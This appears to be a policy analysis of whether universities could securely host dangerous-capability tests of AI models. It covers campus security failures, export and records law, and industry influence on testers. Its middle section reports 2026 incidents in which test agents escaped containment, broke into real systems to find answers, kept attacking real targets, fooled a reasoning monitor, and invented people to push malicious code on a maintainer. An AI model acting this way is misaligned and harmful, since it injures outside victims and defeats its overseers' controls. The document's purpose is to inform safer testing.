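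Criminals attacked several universities in the autumn of 2026. An attack on the University of Copenhagen exposed information on 525,000 people, including national identity numbers, and systems were still down in late October (Markovic, 2026, *Cyberattack on University of Copenhagen exposes data of 525,000 people*). On 9 November, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee asked everyone to shut down their devices and disconnect from its Wi-Fi after a ransomware gang claimed to have stolen its data. Greig (2026), in *Vanderbilt cybersecurity incident impacting campus devices and systems*, links the same gang to attacks on Michigan State University and the University of New Mexico. Four days later, *University of Texas at Arlington warns personal information stolen during cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reported that the university had confirmed a theft but would not say what the hackers had taken.

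These gangs apparently wanted money and attacked general campus systems. An AI laboratory with its own network might have been unaffected, but most university laboratories rely on the campus for email, logins or Wi-Fi, which would have left them much more exposed.

### The Penn State and Georgia Tech settlements

Research for the US military is a closer comparison, because the universities had promised in writing to protect sensitive information. The government accused two of them of breaking that promise. Both cases began when employees sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when someone has obtained its money dishonestly, and keep a share of what it recovers.

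Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle US government allegations that it had not put required security measures in place between 2018 and 2023. The case covered 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA, according to the US Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. Penn State had admitted to the Defense Department that some measures were missing, but it allegedly misstated when it would introduce them and then did not follow its plans for doing so. It also allegedly used a cloud provider that did not meet the department's standard.

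In September 2025, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed to pay $875,000 in a case concerning Astrolavos, a laboratory that did sensitive research on cyber defence. The US Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* reports allegations that the laboratory had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021. The government also alleged that Georgia Tech gave the Defense Department a false security score of 98 for the whole campus, although it had no campus-wide computer system to score.

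Neither university admitted wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. The employees who sued had held senior positions and knew the systems well, but they also stood to gain financially. Penn State's accuser received $250,000, and Georgia Tech's two accusers shared $201,250.

Penn State replied that the government's concerns were mostly about documentation and that nobody had suggested any information was compromised. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) thinks the absence of a breach may have reduced the payment. Penn State's point about the damage is fair, but poor documentation still matters because a university that doesn't know which safeguards it has in place can't tell an AI company whether it is safe to grant access.

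The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* summarises the government's complaint, which alleges that the university routinely gave in to "star researchers" who won large contracts and found the security rules troublesome. Georgia Tech allegedly let the laboratory go without antivirus software to satisfy the professor in charge. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a 2019 email that called such software "a nonstarter". This alleged deference to researchers is more troubling than the missing software. A professor who brought in a major AI company as a partner could have the same influence over a security officer, and RAND's level 4 calls for a security team with the power to refuse.

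Both cases concern NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes it as one of many measures in level 3, the level a host for dangerous AI tests would need. If the allegations are accurate, two large universities with long experience of military research fell short of that measure.

More encouragingly, the Penn State case suggests that one laboratory may be able to meet a standard that a whole campus can't. The accuser, Matthew Decker, was chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory. Decker's lawsuit describes successful efforts to bring that laboratory up to the required standard from 2016 onwards, and obstruction when Decker tried to help the rest of the university do the same (Report on Research Compliance, 2024). This is Decker's own account.

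Companies have been in similar trouble. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) notes that the genome-sequencing firm Illumina settled cybersecurity allegations in July 2025 for $9.8 million, far more than either university paid. A more general weakness was that contractors assessed themselves. An AI company that gives a university access to an unrestricted model should insist on an outside inspection rather than accept the university's self-assessed score.

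### Rules that keep campuses open

Georgia Tech argued that its contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the security rules. This category, usually called fundamental research, covers research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share. It matters a great deal to American universities, and a 1985 presidential directive protects it. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* explains that when national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the means of control is classification, so the government can't just ask the university to be discreet.

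Some universities don't accept classified work on campus. MIT does its classified research at a separate laboratory, and Stanford's openness policy prohibits secret research and, with few exceptions, restrictions on participation based on citizenship. If a federally funded test at such a university produced something too dangerous to publish, the government's main way to keep it secret would be to classify it, which would conflict with the university's policy against classified work on campus.

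Export controls raise a similar problem. Under American law, showing technology to a colleague from another country can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Some technology, including methods for producing certain pathogens, may need a licence before it is shared this way. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a regulation from the US export-control agency, exempts fundamental research results that the researchers intend to publish.

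A university can lose this exemption by accepting certain conditions on its research. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory managed by the University of California, tells its researchers that the exemption applies only if no sponsor or government has to approve publication and the team has accepted no limits based on citizenship. Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* warns that a project that comes under the controls may need training for everyone involved and a formal plan to protect its technology. Oklahoma State University explains that the separate rules on exporting weapons technology use much the same test. A short review to check that a paper doesn't reveal a sponsor's confidential information is usually acceptable, so an ordinary agreement with an AI company need not endanger the exemption, but one that lets the company block a paper because its findings are dangerous probably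 would.

A result also becomes subject to the export rules if researchers themselves choose to restrict it, provided it is the kind of technology the rules cover. Suppose a team publishes its overall findings about a model's capabilities in virology but withholds a method that worked. The published findings stay exempt, but the method may not, and a doctoral student from abroad who helped to produce it might need a licence to keep working with it.

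The exemption also covers only what the research produces. It does not cover controlled technology that a company supplies for the research, even if the university plans to publish a paper. A university with white-box access to a model would therefore have to check whether the company had shared controlled technology.

A university that loses the exemption can still legally run dangerous tests, but it has to find out whether they need a licence. Much of the time they won't. Persuasion transcripts, for instance, are unlikely to need one. But the tests that most need secrecy, those on pathogens and on breaking into computers, are also the most likely to involve controlled technology. If a university limited such a project to citizens, it would exclude many of the doctoral students who do the work in American AI laboratories.

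### Public-records laws

State universities in the United States generally have to give the public copies of their records on request. Private universities mostly do not, and neither do private evaluators. A state university that hosted dangerous-capability tests might receive a request for its virology questions, its transcripts or its correspondence with AI companies. It could promise a company only as much secrecy as state law allowed.

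Public records laws protect university research to different degrees in different states. Ohio exempts unpublished university research. Wisconsin decides many requests case by case, weighing the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy. Penn State receives state money but is largely outside Pennsylvania's records law. Most states also protect trade secrets and details of security systems, so a request for a working software attack would probably fail. But university lawyers would have to recognise the danger in documents that may look harmless to them, such as a list of questions a model got wrong.

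Public records laws also expose mistakes. Much of what the public knows about accidents in American pathogen laboratories comes from records requests. People living near a university that tests AI systems' hacking abilities have a good reason to want access to its incident reports. A state legislature could protect both interests by exempting hazardous test materials from disclosure while requiring universities to report every security failure publicly. Universities will be tempted to ask for a broader exemption because it would also spare them embarrassment.

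### Don't universities already guard patients' records and viruses?

Universities that run hospitals hold the medical records of millions of people, and some store dangerous pathogens securely. Some people argue that this shows universities can also keep test questions secure.

Universities do not have a very good record of protecting personal data. Vanderbilt's medical centre suffered a ransomware attack in 2023, and the recent attack on the University of New Mexico forced its hospital to turn ambulances away. In DSIT's survey, 49% of higher education institutions held personal data on staff or students that they had not protected with techniques such as encryption or anonymisation. Research groups that work with medical data often do better, because they keep it on separate systems where approved users can analyse the records but not copy them. That arrangement would suit virology questions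 and transcripts, but it would be less suitable for hacking tests, where the testers need freedom to build and change their tools.

Pathogen laboratories are the stronger example, because universities have worked under the Select Agent Program's strict rules for years. But those rules do much more to protect organisms, which a thief has to carry out of the building, than to protect knowledge. The methods used to make the modified bird flu viruses, for example, appeared in two of the world's best-known journals.

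A controlled facility is also expensive and can take years to open. Boston University's high-security laboratory for infectious diseases cost about $200 million. Construction finished in 2008, but lawsuits and safety reviews delayed its most dangerous work, and the city did not give final approval for biosafety level 4 research until December 2017. A secure computer room needs no air filters or decontamination showers, so it would cost a small fraction of that and probably open much sooner.

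Most of the expense would come later, in salaries. RAND's level 2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. Level 3 adds regular searches for hidden devices, continual attempts to break in to test the defences, and staff who have dealt with sophisticated attackers. A university would have to pay for all this whether it ran two tests a year or 20. It would also compete for those employees with AI companies, which can pay far more.

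Tight security can also remove the benefits of working on a campus, such as training students and letting outsiders check the results. In a room that met level 3, every researcher would need permission to enter, security staff would monitor what they did, and few students would see the work. Most of the benefits would remain for a question set with modest security needs, but hardly any would for a test built on unpublished software flaws. In that case, the university would have spent a great deal on a laboratory that could just as well be somewhere else.

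## What do the testing accidents of 2026 show about containment?

Containment failed several times in 2026, when models under test broke into real computers and tried to deceive real people. AI companies, a specialist contractor and a government institute hosted these tests. None of the hosts was a university, although the Berkeley-led team produced ExploitGym, the test used in the best-known case.

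### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack at their best. According to its disclosure of the accident (OpenAI, 2026), it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. The models could install software only through an internal service. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

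Problems with the service had begun in May, when agents in other experiments started using it to leave each other messages and some got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both problems at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down, and engineers discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

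Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its own systems.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its decision in June may be excusable, because the agents' activity still seemed to be confined to the research environment. Its response in July is harder to excuse, because engineers knew that agents had seized control of a company system, and the tests restarted two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

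OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July and ended all training and use of the prototype five days later. It has since rebuilt its containment, with some environments now entirely offline, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

### Exercises that were online by mistake

In Anthropic's four cases, the models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, in which a model must break into a fictional company's system and find hidden information. The instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked the connection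 properly, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

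In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up, because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic (2026) revised that view in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model had originally stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it kept going in most of the re-runs. A host therefore can't count on a model to stop when it reaches the boundary of the test environment.

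OpenAI's models also got online in Irregular's exercises, and one broke into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported in August. One contractor's error affected tests for two leading AI companies. A university that bought ready-made exercises would run the same risk unless it checked their internet connections itself.

Meta and Google have had similar accidents. CNN (2026) reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Gemini hacked three companies in the first known breakout by Google's AI.

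### The open connection at UK AISI

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack but set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem to have no legitimate solution.

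In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

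The timing is hard to excuse, because the activity began on Saturday 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI's response was much better. On the morning of 28 July, an alert about unusual data transfers reached the security team, and the evaluators began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers.

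After that it paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before restarting them. It would put finer network controls into its cyber ranges and allow internet access only where staff could justify it. It would monitor tests live and be able to block any action that went outside the test. It would also redesign the tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and check that each task had a legitimate solution.

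Several AISI teams worked on this, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Three weeks later, it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

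A pause of that length would be hard on a university team with a one-year grant, because the team would have to keep paying its staff while they produced no results.

### From three days to seven months

| Case | When agents acted against outsiders | When the host found out | Whom the host told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face the same day; the public on 21 July |
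| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the victims on 27 July, though one victim was hard to reach; the public on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | The affected parties; the public in September |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August; GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publication; the public on 4 August |

Of these hosts, only UK AISI caught agents while they were still acting against outsiders, and even there the alarm came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch tests.

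OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old runs, where it found its first three cases. The search missed the fourth case, which staff came across while collecting records for an independent review by METR. A further search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. A university would have far fewer records to search, but it would need someone with the time and a reason to look.

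Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fairly describes Anthropic's first three cases, because the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks. It isn't quite right about the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face announced before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

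### What a host needs now

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, so a university that wanted early access for hacking tests should expect the same request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out these practices. The test environment should normally have no outside connection except the one to the model. The tester should verify this before every evaluation, and first let the model try to escape under close supervision. The instructions should state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", and leave out claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor should follow each run live, end it if the agent goes too far and alert a person.

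A good computer security department probably has people who can set most of this up, but it is less likely to have someone ready to respond to an alert at any hour. The runs in Anthropic's four cases each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so some would have continued overnight. Agents broke into Hugging Face between a Saturday and a Monday, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday. A university's central IT service may have people on duty at those times, but they would need to know what the test was supposed to do to tell an accident from an agent doing its assigned task.

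A department could get round this by running tests only when somebody is watching, as the Stanford-led team did on a live network. This is probably the safest option for a small team, but it limits the number of runs. It would be impractical for 122 runs on a cyber range, let alone the thousands that companies do.

Software can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its own products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face case, had it been switched on. UK AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow what an agent did. But monitors can be wrong. Anthropic tested a new monitor that examines a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. The host needs someone who understands such weaknesses well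 enough to choose a monitor and check its work.

OpenAI had people on call in June, but they let the run continue. The person who receives an alert therefore needs the authority to stop a run without asking permission, and preferably a standing order to stop first and investigate afterwards. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends that hosts also rehearse an emergency shutdown.

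A department can adopt such a rule quickly and at little expense, but following it will be harder. The person on watch may be a doctoral student who would have to stop their supervisor's experiment. If the company has given the team only a week with the model, a false alarm could mean losing a large part of the project. The power to stop a run should probably belong to someone outside the research group, whose career does not depend on the result.

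Universities have some experience of reporting accidents in biology, but the rules for pathogen research do not cover a hacking agent that escapes, so a university would have to write its own. These should set out in advance who tells the victims, the company that made the model and the public, and how soon. UK AISI told OpenAI six days after the alert, and OpenAI has since said it will work on clearer notification rules for outside testers. A one-day limit would be more sensible for serious cases.

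Legal cover may be the hardest requirement for a university to meet. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Britain and the United States, but the main offences depend on intent or knowledge, so a host that sincerely tried to contain its models probably has little to fear from prosecutors. The owner of a damaged system could still sue, and after the summer of 2026 a host that puts a hacking agent online can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. A department would need the university's lawyers to agree with the AI company on who compensates the victims, and the university's insurer to accept the risk. Freedman and Hadfield think insurance against the worst AI risks is difficult to provide today because insurers have no trusted independent assessment to rely on.

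### What the accidents leave open

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have some of the most experienced security and testing staff in the field. If they could not contain their models, a department with a few researchers and a shared IT service would be unlikely to do better with the same tests. But large hosts are not necessarily safe either. They had the staff to respond within hours once they understood what was happening, but OpenAI and Anthropic took between a week and seven months to understand it. It is also too early to tell how well their new precautions work. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that better isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the basic problem of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

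None of these cases involved a university, but that is only weak evidence in universities' favour. Academic teams have run far fewer hacking tests than the companies have, and mostly with models that were already public, so they have had fewer chances to fail. An accident at a university could also have gone unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months.

When a small university host tests a model on the company's servers, the company can cut off access even if the university's own controls fail. But the university can't disconnect the test completely, because the agent needs a connection to the model. Only an open model running on the university's own machines can work with no outside connection.

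A capable department could therefore reasonably run short hacking tests on isolated machines, with someone watching and the company ready to cut off access. It should not give an agent without safeguards open internet access. UK AISI's security team could shut everything down within an hour, but its agents had already been contacting strangers for three days.

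## Does industry money compromise university testers?

A university that solved its containment problems would still need AI companies to let it test their models. Many of its researchers would probably have taken money from those companies already, and some of its students would hope to work for them.

### How a company can influence a tester

A company can influence research without telling anyone what to write. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company gives grants to researchers whose methods and questions already suit it. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, so their approach spreads even if they are all honest. An AI company might, for instance, favour academics who already test models with small computing budgets, since their tests would tend to find less danger.

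Free computing can also influence research. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged credits from a cloud or AI company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model with downloadable weights, perhaps because credits work only on the vendor's platform. But adjusting for model size halves the gap, and only 940 papers mentioned credits. People testing a closed model have to use the vendor's platform anyway, so for them it matters more whether the company can stop the credits halfway through a test.

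Joint posts and consulting create more direct conflicts of interest, because the same person has obligations to both the university and the company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the Vector Institute in Toronto has had a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia on its faculty, and gets about a third of its money from industry. The paper argues that the institute has said little about ethical problems its funders cause, but acknowledges that the funding may not be the reason.

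If a university buys a company's chatbot for the whole campus, the pressure falls on administrators. The university is paying the company, but it may come to rely on a discount or on software that everyone uses daily, which would give it a reason to avoid a quarrel. A quarrel over one activity can cost a university funding for another. Imperial Tobacco, for example, stopped supporting an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

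The hope of an industry job may matter most to the students who do much of the testing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers, which found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Wanting such a job doesn't necessarily make students lenient, because publishing a serious flaw in a model may improve their chances of getting one. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm better than a move to a university post. Students have less to gain from criticising the company's decision to release the model.

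Access is the remaining way companies can influence testers. Because companies grant it voluntarily, testers have to stay friendly with them, as Lawrence Chan told Axios in July 2026. This may also make it hard for testers to refuse a careless request. When Chris Canal of EquiStamp explained that a harder hacking test would mean buying unpublished flaws, one frontier company replied that its model could just look for new ones on the open internet.

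Chan and Canal were talking about private evaluators, but academics who study social media have had similar trouble. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team in the company's study of the 2020 American election, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". While the study was running, Meta brought in 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the published research did not disclose them. Companies can also withdraw access. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

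A company's control over access to its models is probably a bigger threat to a tester's independence than its money. A university can replace a lost grant with money from another source, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that even academics who test a public product need an account, which the company can restrict.

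### How many academics have ties to industry

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the tenure-track computer scientists at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted funding during graduate study and past jobs, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). Among all the faculty, including those whose history they couldn't establish, the shares are 29% and 47%. The figures include ties from any point in a career, so a professor who was once an intern at Microsoft is counted.

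More recent studies have counted papers instead of people. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers that acknowledge company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted papers with company-affiliated authors. Trišović and Sivaloganathan counted both kinds.

| Study | Papers | Ties to industry |
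|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences | Company funding on 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022, with a peak of 11% in 2020 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language AI, 2000–2024 | A company-affiliated author on 28% overall, and on over a third in 2024 |
| Trišović and Sivaloganathan | 104,226 that cite AI models, 2018–2025 | Private funding, including charities, on about 15%; company co-authors on 9% of computer science papers after 2022, down from 19% |

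The last two rows cover different groups of papers, so their differing trends don't necessarily conflict. The number of papers in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's collection tripled to over 23,000 a year as researchers everywhere began using AI models. Company employees may be writing at least as many papers with academics as before, even as their share of the total falls. They remain very common at the leading language conferences, where the field's most ambitious work appears.

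These studies suggest that most AI papers have no declared company funding, so a university could find testers who don't depend on industry grants. But none of the studies measures privileged access to models.

### What drug trials do and don't imply

Medicine has better evidence on whether funding affects results, because researchers have run thousands of broadly similar trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, pooled the findings of papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

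Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the 1.27 figure and low for the 1.34 figure.

Poor methods did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments, and better at hiding which treatment each patient had received. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane attributes the pattern to biases that the standard checks don't detect.

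Industry funding does not always lead to more favorable results. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than company-funded ones did (*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*). One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs an accurate answer. An AI company that wants to know privately whether its model is dangerous also needs an accurate answer, but it has more reason to want a particular answer when the result will be public or will determine whether it can release the model.

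The result a sponsor wants is also less obvious in AI testing than in drug trials. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company may want a low score on a test of biological weapons skills but a high score on a hacking test, which can be good advertising. Manufacturers also ran many of the sponsored drug trials themselves, whereas a professor with a modest company grant is further removed from the company. The figure of 1.27 therefore can't be applied to AI tests.

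The warning about methods also applies to AI tests, which can follow all the usual rules and still have a design that suits the company. An uplift study, for example, will make a model look less useful if the people without it get unusually good tools. The statistical threshold matters too. In Meta's election research, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. That result was significant on its own (p = 0.015) but not after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.076). The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta had used looser criteria when it was looking for benefits. A university should therefore fix the comparison group, the computing budget and the threshold before it sees any results, and the company should not be able to veto those choices.

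### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, began as a Berkeley project in 2023 and is now a company worth over a billion dollars. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^βA ÷ (e^βA + e^βB)

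The published score is a rescaled version of β. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it in about 64% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead in about 52%. The ranking measures what people like, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous, but companies care a great deal about their place in it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model in private, then publishing only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it launched Llama 4, and Google had ten. No academic laboratory had any. Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck:

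E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the simulated gain from this. One passage puts it at about 100 points for ten versions, and another at about 50 points for 20. Singh and colleagues also entered one model twice on the real site under different names and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The margins of error overlapped in both cases.

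Their other main complaint was that data was distributed unequally. Companies can collect the questions visitors ask their models and use them for training. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many as the site had room for. Arena had tested nine such models for Cohere, the AI company that employs the paper's two lead authors and competes in the ranking. Arena put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the critics' larger estimate depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed.

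Arena seems to be right about luck, since new votes should correct for it. But Meta presumably didn't submit 27 identical models, and a company that submits different versions can pick the one Arena's voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best model. It does help them, but the public sees one score and doesn't know how many others the company discarded. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped this point.

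Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes were in, and to show which models it had retired. It did not agree to the critics' first recommendation, which was to publish the discarded scores. But it had shown some independence the month before. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please voters, and it publicly released more than 2,000 of the contests.

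Arena became a company in April 2025 and launched its first paid product that September (Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*). In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). Annualised revenue from selling evaluations to developers and other businesses reached $30 million in December 2025 and had more than tripled by June 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

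Singh and colleagues criticised practices that predate all of this revenue. They suspect the problems grew gradually out of concessions to large developers. If so, a university project with nothing to sell can still give way to companies whose cooperation it needs.

The University of California's investment arm co-led the January funding round. The university, where the project began, therefore has a stake in a business that earns money from the developers it ranks. Rules about individual researchers' shares would not cover this, so a university that tests models should also disclose its own investments in AI companies.

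### Do the usual safeguards work?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but researchers often don't disclose their ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. They found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Some of these ties are slight, such as having co-written a paper with a Microsoft employee a few years earlier, so the figures are better evidence of poor disclosure than of bias.

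Parts of AI research have been laxer still. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main association for language AI did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Better forms exist, such as the one in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which covers free computing, access to models, past jobs, shares and relatives who work for AI companies, whether or not the authors think they mattered. The paper even reports about $70 of model use, which a Swiss public grant had paid for. Such a form would reveal the dependence on access that funding acknowledgements miss, but it wouldn't reduce that dependence.

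Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to cut financial ties, an approach they call sequestration. Nobody seems to have measured whether a ban on consulting changes the results of AI tests. A ban that covered past ties would exclude a large share of the computer scientists at the four universities Abdalla and Abdalla studied. In the social media research, too, only 21% of authors had a tie to industry, but nearly everyone with six or more papers in the leading journals did. A university could find people without ties, but it would exclude many of the most experienced researchers.

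A narrower rule seems workable. It could bar testers from taking pay from the company whose model they are testing, holding its shares, or discussing a job there until some months after the report is published. This would still be hard on doctoral students who are about to graduate. It may be fairer to let them apply for jobs there but have someone else decide the final wording of the report.

Pooled funds are supposed to stop any one donor from rewarding or punishing a researcher. The tobacco industry had one from 1954, and by 1986 it was boasting of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, but lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. A pooled fund for AI testing would need donations committed for several years and a board that the companies can't appoint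 or dismiss, though it still wouldn't get anyone access to a model.

The right to publish is probably the most valuable safeguard a university can negotiate. Anthropic's outside evaluators can publish their findings after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can reasonably remove trade secrets and instructions for causing harm, but it shouldn't be able to remove an embarrassing score. The contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction, require the report to show where text is missing and send disputes to an outside referee. It should also cover every version tested, including those the company never releases, to prevent a repeat of what happened at Chatbot Arena. Such a contract would also help an American university keep its exemption from export controls.

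Academics may struggle to get these terms on their own. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) notes that mathematicians who work with companies often have less bargaining power and legal support, and it calls on universities and others to provide that support. A standard contract that several universities refuse to weaken would be better still, because a company could not then choose the most accommodating university.

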